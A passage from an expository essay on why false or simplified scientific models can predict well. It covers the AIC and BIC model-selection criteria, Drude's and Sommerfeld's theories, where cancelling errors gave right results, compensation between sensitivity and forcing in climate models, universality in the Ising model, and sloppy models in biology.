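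Sober does not think that prediction accounts for every reasonable use of simplicity. Two students looking out at a lake both think they see a sailboat with a red sail. The simpler hypothesis is that they are looking at the same boat, and under plausible assumptions it also makes their agreement more probable. But if there are twenty objects on the lake and each student picks one at random, the chance that they pick the same one is only 1 in 20. The simpler hypothesis is then more probable overall only if it makes the agreement more than 19 times as probable as the alternative does.

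### A criterion for finding the true model

The statistician Gideon Schwarz proposed a different criterion in 1978, now called the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For each parameter, AIC adds a penalty of 2 and BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. Schwarz wanted to find the model with the highest probability given the data, assuming that all the candidates were equally probable beforehand. As Sober points out, AIC estimates how well the best-fitting member of a family will predict new data, whereas BIC estimates how well the members of the family fit the existing data on average.

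*Information criteria for model selection* (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023) reviews the behaviour of AIC and BIC. A method is *consistent* if the probability that it selects the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. When several candidates contain the truth, the true model means the one with the fewest parameters. BIC is consistent, but AIC is not. In a large sample, AIC keeps a variable with no effect about 16 per cent of the time, and more data do not lower that rate. For BIC the rate is about 3 per cent with 100 observations and 0.2 per cent with 10,000.

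BIC's larger penalty can make predictions worse when a variable has a weak but real effect. In the plant example with unrelated variables and 10,000 observations, suppose *b* is only 0.02, twice its standard error. BIC will leave temperature out about 85 per cent of the time, which adds 0.0004 to the squared error and removes only 0.0001 of estimation variance. In larger samples, some still weaker effects give a higher ratio of added error to variance removed, and this ratio can grow without limit. Under AIC the ratio is limited because the penalty stays fixed as the sample grows.

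Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. A method is *minimax-rate optimal* if its worst error over all possible truths stays within a constant multiple of the lowest worst error any method could achieve. AIC has this property. Yang showed that no consistent method can have it, and neither can averaging the models by their Bayesian probabilities. Zhang and colleagues explain why for criteria that penalize every parameter equally. The penalty must grow without limit as the sample grows to be sure of excluding useless variables, but it must stay bounded to protect against the worst case.

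The strengths of AIC and BIC can be combined in a weaker sense. Zhang and colleagues describe methods, such as using held-out data to choose between AIC and BIC, whose predictions for any fixed truth become as accurate as those of the best candidate model as data accumulate. This is consistent with Yang's theorem, which concerns the worst case at each sample size. A fixed effect eventually becomes easy to detect, but the worst-case effect gets weaker as the sample grows.

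Zhang and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. BIC may predict much better if a few effects are strong and the rest are negligible. AIC may be better for a small pilot study to find genes that might matter in a disease, because a later study can rule out false leads but cannot recover a gene that researchers have already dropped. The usual significance test, which keeps a variable when its estimate is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, is not a safe compromise either. Yang (2006), in *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, found that it performs poorly for estimation even in a regression with a single slope.

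### What the criteria take for granted

Norton objects to the wider lesson that Forster and Sober drew. Akaike's derivation assumes that a random process generated the data, that the sample is large and that the true hypothesis belongs to the model, but it does not assume that nature is simple. The penalty for extra parameters follows from these assumptions, and Norton thinks we need not read it as a reward for simplicity. He objects in particular to extending the argument to Copernicus and Ptolemy, because the case for Copernicus's simpler system does not depend essentially on random error. The omitted-variable condition supports him here. If there is no random error (σ = 0), leaving out a variable with a real effect never improves the predictions, unless the kept variables already reproduce it exactly.

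Sober's position in 2002 is close to Norton's, since he accepts that simplicity may need a different justification in each kind of problem, usually with the help of empirical assumptions. Norton also notes that the criterion needs extra terms if the truth may lie outside the model. Takeuchi's criterion, which Zhang and colleagues describe, allows for this by replacing the number of parameters with a quantity calculated from the data, but it still relies on assumptions about how the data arise.

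Norton's second complaint is that AIC counts parameters without regard to where they came from. After seeing 55 heads in 100 tosses, someone could propose a model in which the chance of heads is exactly 0.55. This model has no adjustable parameters, so AIC does not penalize it, and its score of −68.81 is better than the fair-coin model's. According to *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection*, Forster and Sober foresaw this problem and argued that their wider framework rules out such ad hoc use. In practice, the parameter count is meaningful only if the statistician fixes the list of models before looking at the data.

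More data does not always make the true model predict better than the false one. One reason is the factor 1 − ρ² in the condition, where ρ is the correlation between sunshine and temperature. If ρ is 0.999, the false model predicts better up to about 50,000 observations. In a greenhouse where the heating rises exactly in step with the light, ρ is 1 and the false model predicts better for any number of observations. Data collected there cannot separate the effects of light and heat, which would require days on which the two vary separately. In models with many parameters, the data may barely constrain some combinations of parameters.

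The true model may also not be among the candidates. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of incorrect regression models in which BIC almost certainly selects the one with fewer parameters when the sample is large, although the other predicts better. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a statistician who fits polynomials to data that follow the exponential curve *e*ˣ. No polynomial equals *e*ˣ, but a low-degree one can be very close. If the observations are spread evenly between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the best quadratic is never off by more than 0.015. With noise of variance 1, adding a cubic term would improve predictions only after some 36,000 observations. More data would justify adding higher powers of *x* one at a time, but the fitted model would always be a polynomial.

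The philosophers Wayne Myrvold and William Harper, who want a richer standard of empirical success than predictive accuracy, describe cases where the hypothesis that AIC selects fails when extrapolated. This doesn't trouble Norton, who argues that we should expect extrapolation to succeed only if the truth lies within the models considered. But scientists seldom know whether it does, and they can't find out from a good AIC score. The quadratic that fits so well between 0 and 1 gives about 26 at *x* = 5, where the true value is about 148.

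## Right results from errors that cancel

A quadratic can predict an exponential curve well between 0 and 1 because the two curves lie close together there. But a model can also predict well when it is far from the truth, if its errors offset each other, as the surveyor's wrong height and faulty instrument did. Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals is a standard example. It gave nearly the right value for one measurable quantity, although its electrons moved about ten times too slowly and held about a hundred times too much heat.

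### Drude's theory of metals

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that, at a given temperature, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is about the same for different metals. Some two decades later, Ludvig Lorenz found that this ratio is proportional to the absolute temperature. Dividing by the temperature therefore gives nearly the same constant for every metal, the Lorenz number:

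*L* = κ/(σ*T*)

Here κ is the thermal conductivity, σ the electrical conductivity and *T* the absolute temperature. At 0 °C, measured values of κ/(σ*T*) range from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K² for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K² for niobium.

Drude worked out his theory only three years after the discovery of the electron. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of classical particles that fly about freely and now and then hit a heavy, fixed ion. Each collision sends the electron off in a random direction, so it loses whatever drift an electric field had given it. If electrons have on average been accelerating for a time τ since their last collision, a field *E* gives them an average drift speed of *eE*τ/*m*, where *e* is the electron's charge and *m* its mass. With *n* electrons per unit volume, the conductivity is

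σ = *ne*²τ/*m*

The same electrons carry heat. Those crossing from the hotter side of a metal bar had their last collision in a slightly hotter place, so they bring more energy than those going the other way. The kinetic theory of gases gives

κ = ⅓*v*²τ*c*

where *v*² is the electrons' average squared speed and *c* is their heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the electrons in a unit volume by one degree. Nobody could calculate τ, but it drops out of the ratio:

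*L* = *mv*²*c*/(3*ne*²*T*)

In a classical gas, the average kinetic energy of a particle, ½*mv*², is (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *c* is (3/2)*nk*. Substituting both, we get

*L* = (3/2)(*k*/*e*)² = 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²

This is about half the typical measured value, and it is the same for all metals and temperatures, as Wiedemann, Franz and Lorenz had found. In 1936 the physicists Nevill Mott and Harry Jones still called the explanation of this law the theory's greatest success.

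Drude published a value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the measured range. According to Singh (2024), in *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction*, Drude used one time for the electrical conductivity and twice that time for the thermal conductivity. Hendrik Lorentz corrected this in 1905 by using a single time for both. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, says the slip has no scientific or philosophical significance. But it made the theory look better than it was, since the consistent value is only about half the lowest measured one. *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922*, a history of the period, says Drude's theory has "a curious epistemological status", because a more careful calculation might not have kept the agreement with experiment.

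### Correcting one error at a time

In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld recalculated the Lorenz number with quantum theory. At most two electrons can occupy each energy level in a metal, so they fill the levels from the bottom up, and those at the top have a great deal of energy even at absolute zero. This top energy is the Fermi energy, ε. In silver it is 5.5 electronvolts, about 233 times the thermal energy *kT* at 0 °C.

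The electrons that carry current and heat have energies near ε, so they move much faster than particles in a classical gas. But few electrons can absorb heat, because most have no empty level within reach. Sommerfeld's theory gives

*v*² = 2ε/*m* and *c* = (π²/2)(*kT*/ε)*nk*

Drude's value for *v*² is therefore too small by a factor of (2/3)(ε/*kT*), which is 156 for silver at 0 °C. The heat capacity is too large by a factor of (3/π²)(ε/*kT*), which is 71. (Pizzochero's closing remarks have these errors the wrong way round, but the calculation in the body of the paper is right.) When we put Sommerfeld's values into the formula for *L*, the Fermi energy and the temperature both cancel:

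*L* = (π²/3)(*k*/*e*)² = 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²

This is 2.19 times the classical value in every metal and at every temperature, so Drude's errors offset each other equally well everywhere.

Pizzochero tested what would happen if someone corrected only one of them. The formulas give these results for silver at 0 °C:

| Version of the theory | Squared speed (m²/s²) | Heat capacity per electron | Lorenz number (WΩ/K²) |
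|---|---|---|---|
| Drude, with one collision time | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5*k* | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the speed corrected | 1.9 × 10¹² | 1.5*k* | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Only the heat capacity corrected | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.021*k* | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sommerfeld | 1.9 × 10¹² | 0.021*k* | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each partly corrected theory contains more truth than Drude's, but its prediction is about a hundred times worse. Both theories also get the effect of temperature wrong. Correcting only the speed would make the ratio of the conductivities independent of temperature, and correcting only the heat capacity would make it grow as the square of the temperature.

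Scientists still get right results from errors that cancel. Pizzochero cites calculations that add up several contributions to find the energy needed to create a metal surface. One common approximation usually overestimates the exchange contribution and greatly underestimates the correlation contribution, but the total is accurate. A refined version improves both contributions but gives a less accurate total.

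Drude had not used the ratio of the conductivities to build his theory, so by a common standard this was a novel prediction. Realists usually count such predictions as the best evidence that a theory is approximately true, since success would otherwise seem a miracle. Pizzochero concludes that this success was a coincidence. That seems right about the number Drude got, but less so about the law that the ratio is nearly the same across metals. Pizzochero derives Sommerfeld's value by putting the new speed and heat capacity into Drude's formula for *L*. The collision time drops out of that formula because the same electrons carry both charge and heat and the same collisions interrupt both flows. Drude was right about this, and it explains much of why the law holds even for metals with very different conductivities. His success was therefore good evidence that electrons carry the heat in metals,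 but not that they form a classical gas.

### Where the errors do not cancel

The heat capacity of a metal does not depend on how fast its electrons move, so nothing offsets Drude's error there. At room temperature the vibrations of the atoms in a solid contribute about 3*k* per atom. If each free electron added 1.5*k*, a metal with one free electron per atom, such as silver, would have a heat capacity of 4.5*k* per atom, but the measured value is about 3*k*. Physicists had no good explanation for this discrepancy until Sommerfeld's theory reduced the electrons' contribution to about 0.02*k*.

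The thermoelectric effect also exposes the error. When one end of a metal bar is hotter than the other, electrons drift towards the cold end until they have built up a voltage that stops the flow. The drift due to the temperature difference and the opposite drift due to the voltage are both proportional to τ, so τ cancels again. In Drude's theory the voltage per degree is

*c*/(3*ne*) = *k*/(2*e*) = 43 microvolts

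The speed doesn't appear separately in this formula, and the result is far too large, since metals at room temperature typically produce a few microvolts per degree. Sommerfeld's heat capacity lowers the prediction for silver to 0.6 microvolts per degree, but the measured value is about 1.5, with the opposite sign. Like Drude, Sommerfeld left out the electric forces that the ions exert on electrons between collisions.

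Drude's speed also misleads about what electrons collide with. Lattice vibrations and impurities scatter them, but his speed makes it seem plausible that they bounce off ions. With a typical τ of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds and a speed of 10⁵ metres per second, an electron travels about a nanometre between collisions, only a few times the distance between neighbouring atoms. At the true speed of about 10⁶ metres per second, it travels about ten nanometres and passes dozens of ions.

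### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

Twelve years earlier, Sommerfeld had himself derived a correct result from a false theory. In 1913 Niels Bohr had explained the main lines in hydrogen's spectrum by supposing that its electron can circle the nucleus only in orbits whose angular momentum is a whole multiple of ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π). The energy of the *n*th orbit is then −13.6/*n*² electronvolts, and the atom emits light when the electron jumps to a lower orbit. But Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that hydrogen's bright red line is two lines very close together, and Bohr's formula did not account for this *fine structure*.

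Sommerfeld allowed elliptical orbits as well as circular ones, and required two quantities to be whole multiples of ħ. One was the angular momentum, *a*ħ. The other, *r*ħ, measured the electron's motion towards and away from the nucleus, summed over one full trip in and out. In Newton's mechanics the energy depends only on the sum *n* = *a* + *r*, so the ellipses have the same energies as Bohr's circles.

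Relativity changes this, because the electron moves fastest near the nucleus and its momentum there is larger than Newton's mechanics would give. The ellipse no longer closes, and its nearest point to the nucleus moves round a little on every trip. Sommerfeld worked out the shape of this orbit, applied his two conditions and obtained

*E* = *mc*² [1 + α²/(*r* + √(*a*² − α²))²]^(−1/2)

where *c* is now the speed of light and α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. The energy now depends on *a* and *r* separately. For *n* = 2 there is a circle, with *a* = 2 and *r* = 0, and an ellipse, with *a* = 1 and *r* = 1. To a good approximation they differ by α⁴*mc*²/32, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts. That is about one part in 75,000 of the level's energy.

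In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with relativity. Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, and Walter Gordon solved it for hydrogen and got exactly Sommerfeld's formula. But Dirac's theory has no orbits, and its electron has *spin*, an angular momentum of its own, which nobody had yet proposed in 1916. Physicists now attribute much of the fine structure to the interaction between the electron's spin and its motion round the nucleus. Sommerfeld's *a* is the total angular momentum, including spin, plus one half.

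### The case for coincidence

The physicist Ralph Kronig called this agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". Erwin Schrödinger, who had tried to derive the fine structure himself, also thought it was luck. Around the end of 1925 he wrote down a relativistic wave equation that didn't include spin. As Barley, Ruffing and Suslov (2025) explain in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective*, its solutions have the same form as Sommerfeld's formula, but *a* and *r* take the values ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. The difference between the levels at *n* = 2 is then 8/3 times too large. Schrödinger withheld this work and published a version without relativity.

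Replacing orbits with waves, a step towards the truth, therefore made the prediction worse, as correcting only one of Drude's errors does. Keppeler, in *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations*, calculated why. He used an approximation to Dirac's theory in which the electron follows a classical path but has wave properties and a spin. The conditions become

angular momentum = ħ(whole number + ½ ± ½)

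in-and-out motion = ħ(whole number + ½ ± ½)

The first ½ in each line comes from the wave and the ±½ comes from the spin, which turns through exactly one full circle during each cycle of the motion. The total is always a whole number, as Sommerfeld had assumed. If we include only one of these terms, we get half-integers and the wrong fine structure.

For the angular momentum, this full turn happens under any force that depends only on distance from the centre. For the in-and-out motion, Keppeler found it by a separate calculation for hydrogen and called the result a "freak of nature". He also found that Sommerfeld's formula gives the wrong number of states for each energy. It allows one state at the lowest level, where there are two.

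### The case for shared structure

Werner Heisenberg wondered whether an underlying symmetry might explain the agreement, and in 1983 Lawrence Biedenharn argued that it does. Sommerfeld had simplified the moving ellipse by viewing it from a rotating frame, in which the orbit closes. Biedenharn showed that a matching transformation removes the spin from Dirac's equation and becomes Sommerfeld's rotating frame in the classical limit. He also argued that the errors cannot have cancelled, because wave mechanics does not change the energies. But Vickers (2018) points out in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* that Biedenharn left out relativity when he showed this about the energies.

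Vickers, a philosopher, had written in 2012 that a realist could almost certainly not explain the success of Sommerfeld's theory by its truth, but in the later paper he tries to. He no longer needs Sommerfeld's orbits to be real, only the theory to have enough of the right mathematical structure, a position close to structural realism. He starts with Bohr's energies, which do not change if we replace the whole numbers *a* and *r* with half-integers, because their sum is still a whole number. The difference between the old rules and the wave rules is therefore "idle" in this case. Vickers extends the argument to relativity by noting that Dirac's equation still gives the fine-structure formula in the classical limit. He adds that Dirac never assumed spin. It follows from making the theory relativistic, as the moving ellipse does in Sommerfeld's theory, and Vickers thinks spin and the moving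 ellipse play the same role.

This extension is the weak point, because with relativity the energy depends on *a* and *r* separately, so replacing whole numbers with half-integers changes the energies, as Schrödinger found. Vickers replies that nobody can remove the spin from Dirac's equation to see its effect, and that the spin in Keppeler's approximation is a different, classical thing. But a negatively charged pion has no spin and can take an electron's place in an atom, and Schrödinger's abandoned equation is the right one for it. Sommerfeld's derivation uses only the particle's charge and mass, so it would give the same formula with a larger mass. Even leaving aside the nuclear force on the pion, that formula would make the energy difference at *n* = 2 too small by a factor of 8/3.

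Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, sides with Schrödinger. He shows that an approximate rule much like Sommerfeld's, but with the extra ½, gives the exact energies for several other problems, including vibrating molecules and the harmonic oscillator. Most of these have different symmetries, so a symmetry of hydrogen is unlikely to be the explanation. The result also partly supports Vickers, since it implies that the details the approximation leaves out do not affect the energies. But Suslov starts from Dirac's equation, which already includes spin, so his result does not explain how Sommerfeld got the right energies without it.

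Both sides are partly right. In Sommerfeld's theory, Schrödinger's equation and Keppeler's approximation, the energy is the same function of the angular momentum and the in-and-out motion. This function is real shared structure, and it comes from relativity and the inverse-square attraction of the nucleus, which Sommerfeld had right. The theories differ in the values they allow for those two quantities. Sommerfeld's whole numbers were correct because the two effects he left out cancel.

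The formula's accuracy also hid problems with the theory. The formula gave the energy levels, but predicting the spectrum also requires a rule for which jumps between them occur. Vickers reports that physicists considered six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, with different rules, none of which matched the observations perfectly. The theory also failed for atoms in magnetic fields and for neutral helium, but most physicists remained satisfied with its account of hydrogen. In January 1926 Bohr wrote that if the match had been less exact, physicists would not have been "tempted to apply mechanics as crudely as we believed possible".

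### Climate models that matched past warming

Drude and Sommerfeld did not know that their errors would cancel. Climate modellers, by contrast, know the past temperatures that a model should reproduce, and this knowledge can influence which combinations of assumptions they keep.

Two uncertain quantities largely determine how much warming a model produces. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Radiative forcing* is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by factors such as greenhouse gases. Aerosols, which are small particles in the air, mostly cool the climate, so they offset an uncertain amount of the forcing from greenhouse gases.

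A simple energy balance shows how these can compensate. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. If *F* is the total forcing, *Q* the heat going into the oceans and *S* the climate sensitivity, then

warming so far = *S* × (*F* − *Q*)/3.7

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, used estimates of 0.7 °C for the observed warming and 0.7 watts per square metre for *Q*. To reproduce that warming, a model with a sensitivity of 2 °C needs a forcing of 2.0 watts per square metre, and a model with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C needs only 1.3. If greenhouse gases contribute 2.6, aerosols and other factors must take away 0.6 in the first model and 1.3 in the second. Both models reproduce the past warming, but after a doubling of carbon dioxide the first will eventually warm by 2 °C and the second by 4.5 °C.

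Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern in real models. Total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and models with higher sensitivity tended to have less forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. Knutti found a weaker relation of the same kind in the next generation of models, with a correlation of about −0.5, and thought it unlikely to be chance. He suggested that modellers may choose among uncertain forcings and ways of representing clouds partly by how well the results match observations.

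Knutti did not consider this a fault. He argued that past warming should count as a constraint on the models, like any other observation used to develop them, and no longer as an independent test. The match would then show only that a model's assumptions are consistent with the record. The case that humans caused most of the recent warming did not depend on this match, because researchers had based it on the pattern of warming over space and time. They can identify the cause from that pattern even after subtracting the global average.

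But models could match the observed warming even if they left out some aerosol effects. Only 7 of the 23 models that Knutti examined included how aerosols brighten clouds. If adding the missing aerosol effects had lowered the forcing by another 0.5 watts per square metre, the models would have warmed too little. To restore the match by changing only the sensitivity, the average sensitivity would have had to rise from 3.2 °C to at least 5.2 °C, which would imply much more long-term warming. Knutti thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect was smaller than most aerosol models suggested.

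He also used many runs of a simpler model to test how much the compensation affected forecasts. A correlation of −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20 per cent. A correlation of −0.8 cut it by more than half in the twentieth century and the early twenty-first, but had little effect by 2100. In the scenario he used, greenhouse gases far outweighed aerosols by then, so differences in aerosol forcing could no longer offset differences in sensitivity.

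A 2011 study, *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback in the modeled 20th century temperature response*, similarly concluded that giving more weight to the models that best matched the past would not narrow the range of projections. The models reproduced twentieth-century temperatures well for different reasons, while their projections depended much more on how strongly each model's climate amplifies warming. Regional temperatures did reveal errors in three of the models, which warmed the tropics too much and the Arctic too little because they distributed the forcing unrealistically over the globe.

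## Why models with false details can predict well

When errors cancel, as Drude's did, correcting only one of them ruins the prediction. Other errors do little harm even on their own, because the predicted quantity hardly depends on the detail the model omits or gets wrong. The best-understood examples come from the physics of critical points, where a model with no molecules accurately predicts how a fluid behaves.

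### A magnet on a grid and a boiling fluid

In a sealed vessel, liquid water and its vapour have different densities. The difference shrinks as the temperature rises, and it vanishes at the critical temperature, which for water is 374 °C. Close to the critical temperature, *T*c, the difference follows a simple law:

density difference is proportional to (1 − *T*/*T*c)^β

The number β is a *critical exponent*. If β is 0.326, bringing a fluid a hundred times closer to its critical temperature makes the density difference about 4.5 times smaller.

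The *Ising model*, which Ernest Ising and Wilhelm Lenz developed in the 1920s, represents a magnet as a grid of "spins" that can each point only up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, but heat disrupts this alignment. Below a critical temperature, most spins point the same way and the grid is magnetized. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes the model as a shortcut that captures the main qualitative features of a magnet without the difficult physics of real atoms.

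Just below its critical temperature, the magnetization of the grid follows the same law as the density difference in a fluid. Rychkov (2020), in *3D Ising Model*, reports calculations that imply an exponent β of 0.326 for a three-dimensional grid. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists measurements on real fluids, including 0.324 ± 0.002, which agrees with the model, and 0.341 ± 0.002, which is slightly too high to agree. A second exponent describes how fast the patches of matching spins grow as the grid nears its critical temperature. Rychkov gives 0.630 for the model, 0.629 ± 0.003 for a mixture of two liquids and 0.64 ± 0.01 for a magnetic crystal.

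A fluid has patches that are more or less dense than average, and near the critical point these behave statistically like patches of up and down spins, even though the fluid has no grid and nothing in it points up or down. Physicists put the fluid, the crystal and the model in one *universality class*, a group of systems with different parts but the same critical exponents.

### How the details drop out

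Physicists explain universality with the *renormalization group*, a method for finding which details of a system still matter at large scales. They remove some fine detail, for instance by ignoring every second spin, and work out how strongly the remaining spins would have to influence one another to behave exactly as before. They repeat this many times to see which influences grow and which fade.

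For a single line of spins the calculation is short. Let *K* be the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. The correlation between two neighbours, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree, is tanh *K*. Between spins two places apart it is tanh² *K*. If we ignore every second spin, the spins that are now neighbours used to be two places apart, so their new coupling *K*′ must satisfy

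tanh *K*′ = tanh² *K*

Starting from *K* = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. It shrinks toward zero from any finite starting value, so at any temperature above absolute zero, distant spins are practically independent and the line never becomes magnetized.

On a square or cubic grid, the coupling fades in this way only above the critical temperature. Below it, the coupling grows with each step. At the critical temperature, the couplings settle at values that further steps don't change, which physicists call a *fixed point*. Ignoring spins on these grids also creates new couplings between spins that are farther apart, so physicists have to track many couplings.

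In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) repeatedly removed spins from a 64 × 64 grid with 13 parameters, a magnetic field and couplings between nearby spins. At each step they calculated how precisely the parameters could be worked out from the remaining spins. Two combinations of parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the field, stayed easy to determine. The others became harder to determine with every step because they had less and less effect on the remaining spins.

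To bring a fluid to its critical point, an experimenter must likewise adjust two quantities, temperature and pressure. The shapes of the fluid's molecules and the exact forces between them correspond to couplings that shrink at larger scales.

The same reasoning gives the exponent. At the fixed point for three dimensions, Rychkov's figures imply that each doubling of the scale multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3.005. It also multiplies the magnetization by 1.432, once we rescale the remaining spins to look like the original ones. Any system that approaches this fixed point must therefore have 1.432 times the magnetization when it is 3.005 times as far below its critical temperature, so

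β = log 1.432 / log 3.005 = 0.326

The most persistent of the other details shrinks to 56 per cent of its size with each doubling, and to 0.3 per cent after ten. Farther from the critical temperature, the patches of matching spins are smaller, so fewer doublings fit within them and such details still have some effect. This may explain part of the disagreement between measurements of β, which experimenters make at various distances from the critical point.

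Only some quantities are universal. The critical temperature depends on the details that do not affect the exponent, so the Ising model cannot predict water's value of 374 °C. Machta and colleagues add that the version with only nearest-neighbour couplings describes liquid mixtures, and even magnets, poorly at the scale of single spins.

The argument for three dimensions is also mathematically incomplete. According to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022), nobody had yet proved that the three-dimensional grid has the large-scale symmetry that calculations like Rychkov's assume. The evidence for the symmetry is strong, however, because direct simulation of the grid and the calculation both give 0.6300 for the second exponent.

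### A coarser model that fails

*Mean-field theory* simplifies the Ising model further by replacing each spin's neighbours with their average. A spin in a steady field *h* has an average value of tanh(*h*/*T*), where we measure both the field and the temperature in units of the coupling. If a spin has *z* neighbours, each with the average value *m*, then the field on it is *zm*, and it must have the same average itself:

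*m* = tanh(*zm*/*T*)

When *T* is greater than *z*, the only solution is *m* = 0. When *T* is smaller, there are also solutions in which the grid is magnetized, so the critical temperature *T*c is *z*. Just below *T*c, *m* is small, so we can replace tanh *x* with *x* − *x*³/3. This gives *m*² ≈ 3(1 − *T*/*T*c), so β is ½ for every grid.

On a square grid each spin has four neighbours, so mean-field theory gives a critical temperature of 4. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives the true value, 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269.

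| Grid | Critical temperature, mean-field | Critical temperature, actual | β, mean-field | β, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | never orders | ½ | none |
| Square | 4 | 2.269 | ½ | ⅛ |
| Cubic | 6 | 4.51 | ½ | 0.326 |

The field from real neighbours fluctuates, and as Kadanoff explains, a fluctuating field aligns a spin less effectively than a steady one with the same average. Mean-field theory therefore exaggerates the tendency to order, most severely on a line. At a temperature of 1, it predicts that 98 per cent of the spins on a line point the same way. In fact, about one in eight pairs of neighbours disagrees, and the direction reverses at each of these breaks, so a long line has about as many up spins as down spins. On a square or cubic grid, chains of matching neighbours can go round a break.

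Johannes van der Waals's 1873 equation for fluids is a mean-field theory too. It accounts for the space molecules take up and the attraction between them, with separate constants for each fluid, none of which the Ising model includes. But the equation gives a β of ½, and *Thermodynamic Properties of the van der Waals Fluid* (2014) concludes that its exponents agree poorly with experiment. More molecular detail wouldn't help, because a mean-field model must give ½ at an ordinary critical point, as *Liquid-liquid criticality in a fluid whose two structures favor mixing* (2026) points out. The Ising model contains much less truth about fluids, but it includes the fluctuations that the exponent depends on.

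Van der Waals knew that his equation failed near the critical point, but elsewhere it was accurate enough to be useful. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used it to extrapolate the properties of cold helium from measurements at higher temperatures and pressures, and learned enough from this to design the first apparatus that liquefied helium.

### Sloppy models

Most sciences have no renormalization group to show which details matter, but researchers have found a similar imbalance in many large models. The physicist James Sethna and colleagues call a model *sloppy* if its predictions depend strongly on a few "stiff" combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), Transtrum, Machta and colleagues argue that this is why simple theories can describe complicated systems.

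A standard formula for reactions that an enzyme speeds up shows how this happens. If *A* is the concentration of the substance that reacts, the speed of the reaction is

speed = *kA*/(*K* + *A*)

When *A* is much smaller than *K*, the speed is nearly (*k*/*K*)*A*, so only the ratio of the two parameters matters. With *k* = 10 and *K* = 1,000, the speed at *A* = 10 is 0.0990. Making both parameters ten times larger changes it to 0.0999. Measurements at low concentrations can therefore determine the ratio well while leaving each parameter uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

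In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues (2004) modelled how a line of rat tumour cells responds to two growth factors through a network of signalling proteins. They fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After fitting, the plausible range of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave precise predictions of what would happen when experimenters interfered with the network, and experiments confirmed some of them.

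In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) asked how precisely someone would have to measure the parameters directly to make one of these predictions as well as the fitted model did. The prediction was the activity of a protein called ERK over time, with one branch of the network blocked. It involved 24 of the parameters, and all 24 would have to be known to within 25 per cent. If a single important one were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be nearly useless, even with precise values for the other 23. Fitting the model had constrained the combinations of parameters that mattered to the prediction without constraining any one parameter.

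Gutenkunst and colleagues then examined 17 published models of cell division, daily rhythms, metabolism and other processes, and found that all were sloppy. When they fitted the models to 100 simulated data points per parameter, many parameters in most of the models were still uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

Sloppiness depends on what researchers measure as well as on the model. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) notes that a biological model is not sloppy if researchers design experiments to measure one parameter at a time. The Ising model is not sloppy either, unless one looks only at large scales.

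Modellers can sometimes remove the parameters that hardly matter. Transtrum and colleagues describe a reduction of the growth-factor model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The reduced model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of its 12 parameters combines seven from the original.

Such predictions are reliable only if they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. In the enzyme example, the two sets of parameters give speeds within 1 per cent of each other at *A* = 10, but speeds of 5.0 and 9.1 at *A* = 1,000. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) warn that poorly determined parameters can spoil predictions beyond the data used to fit them.

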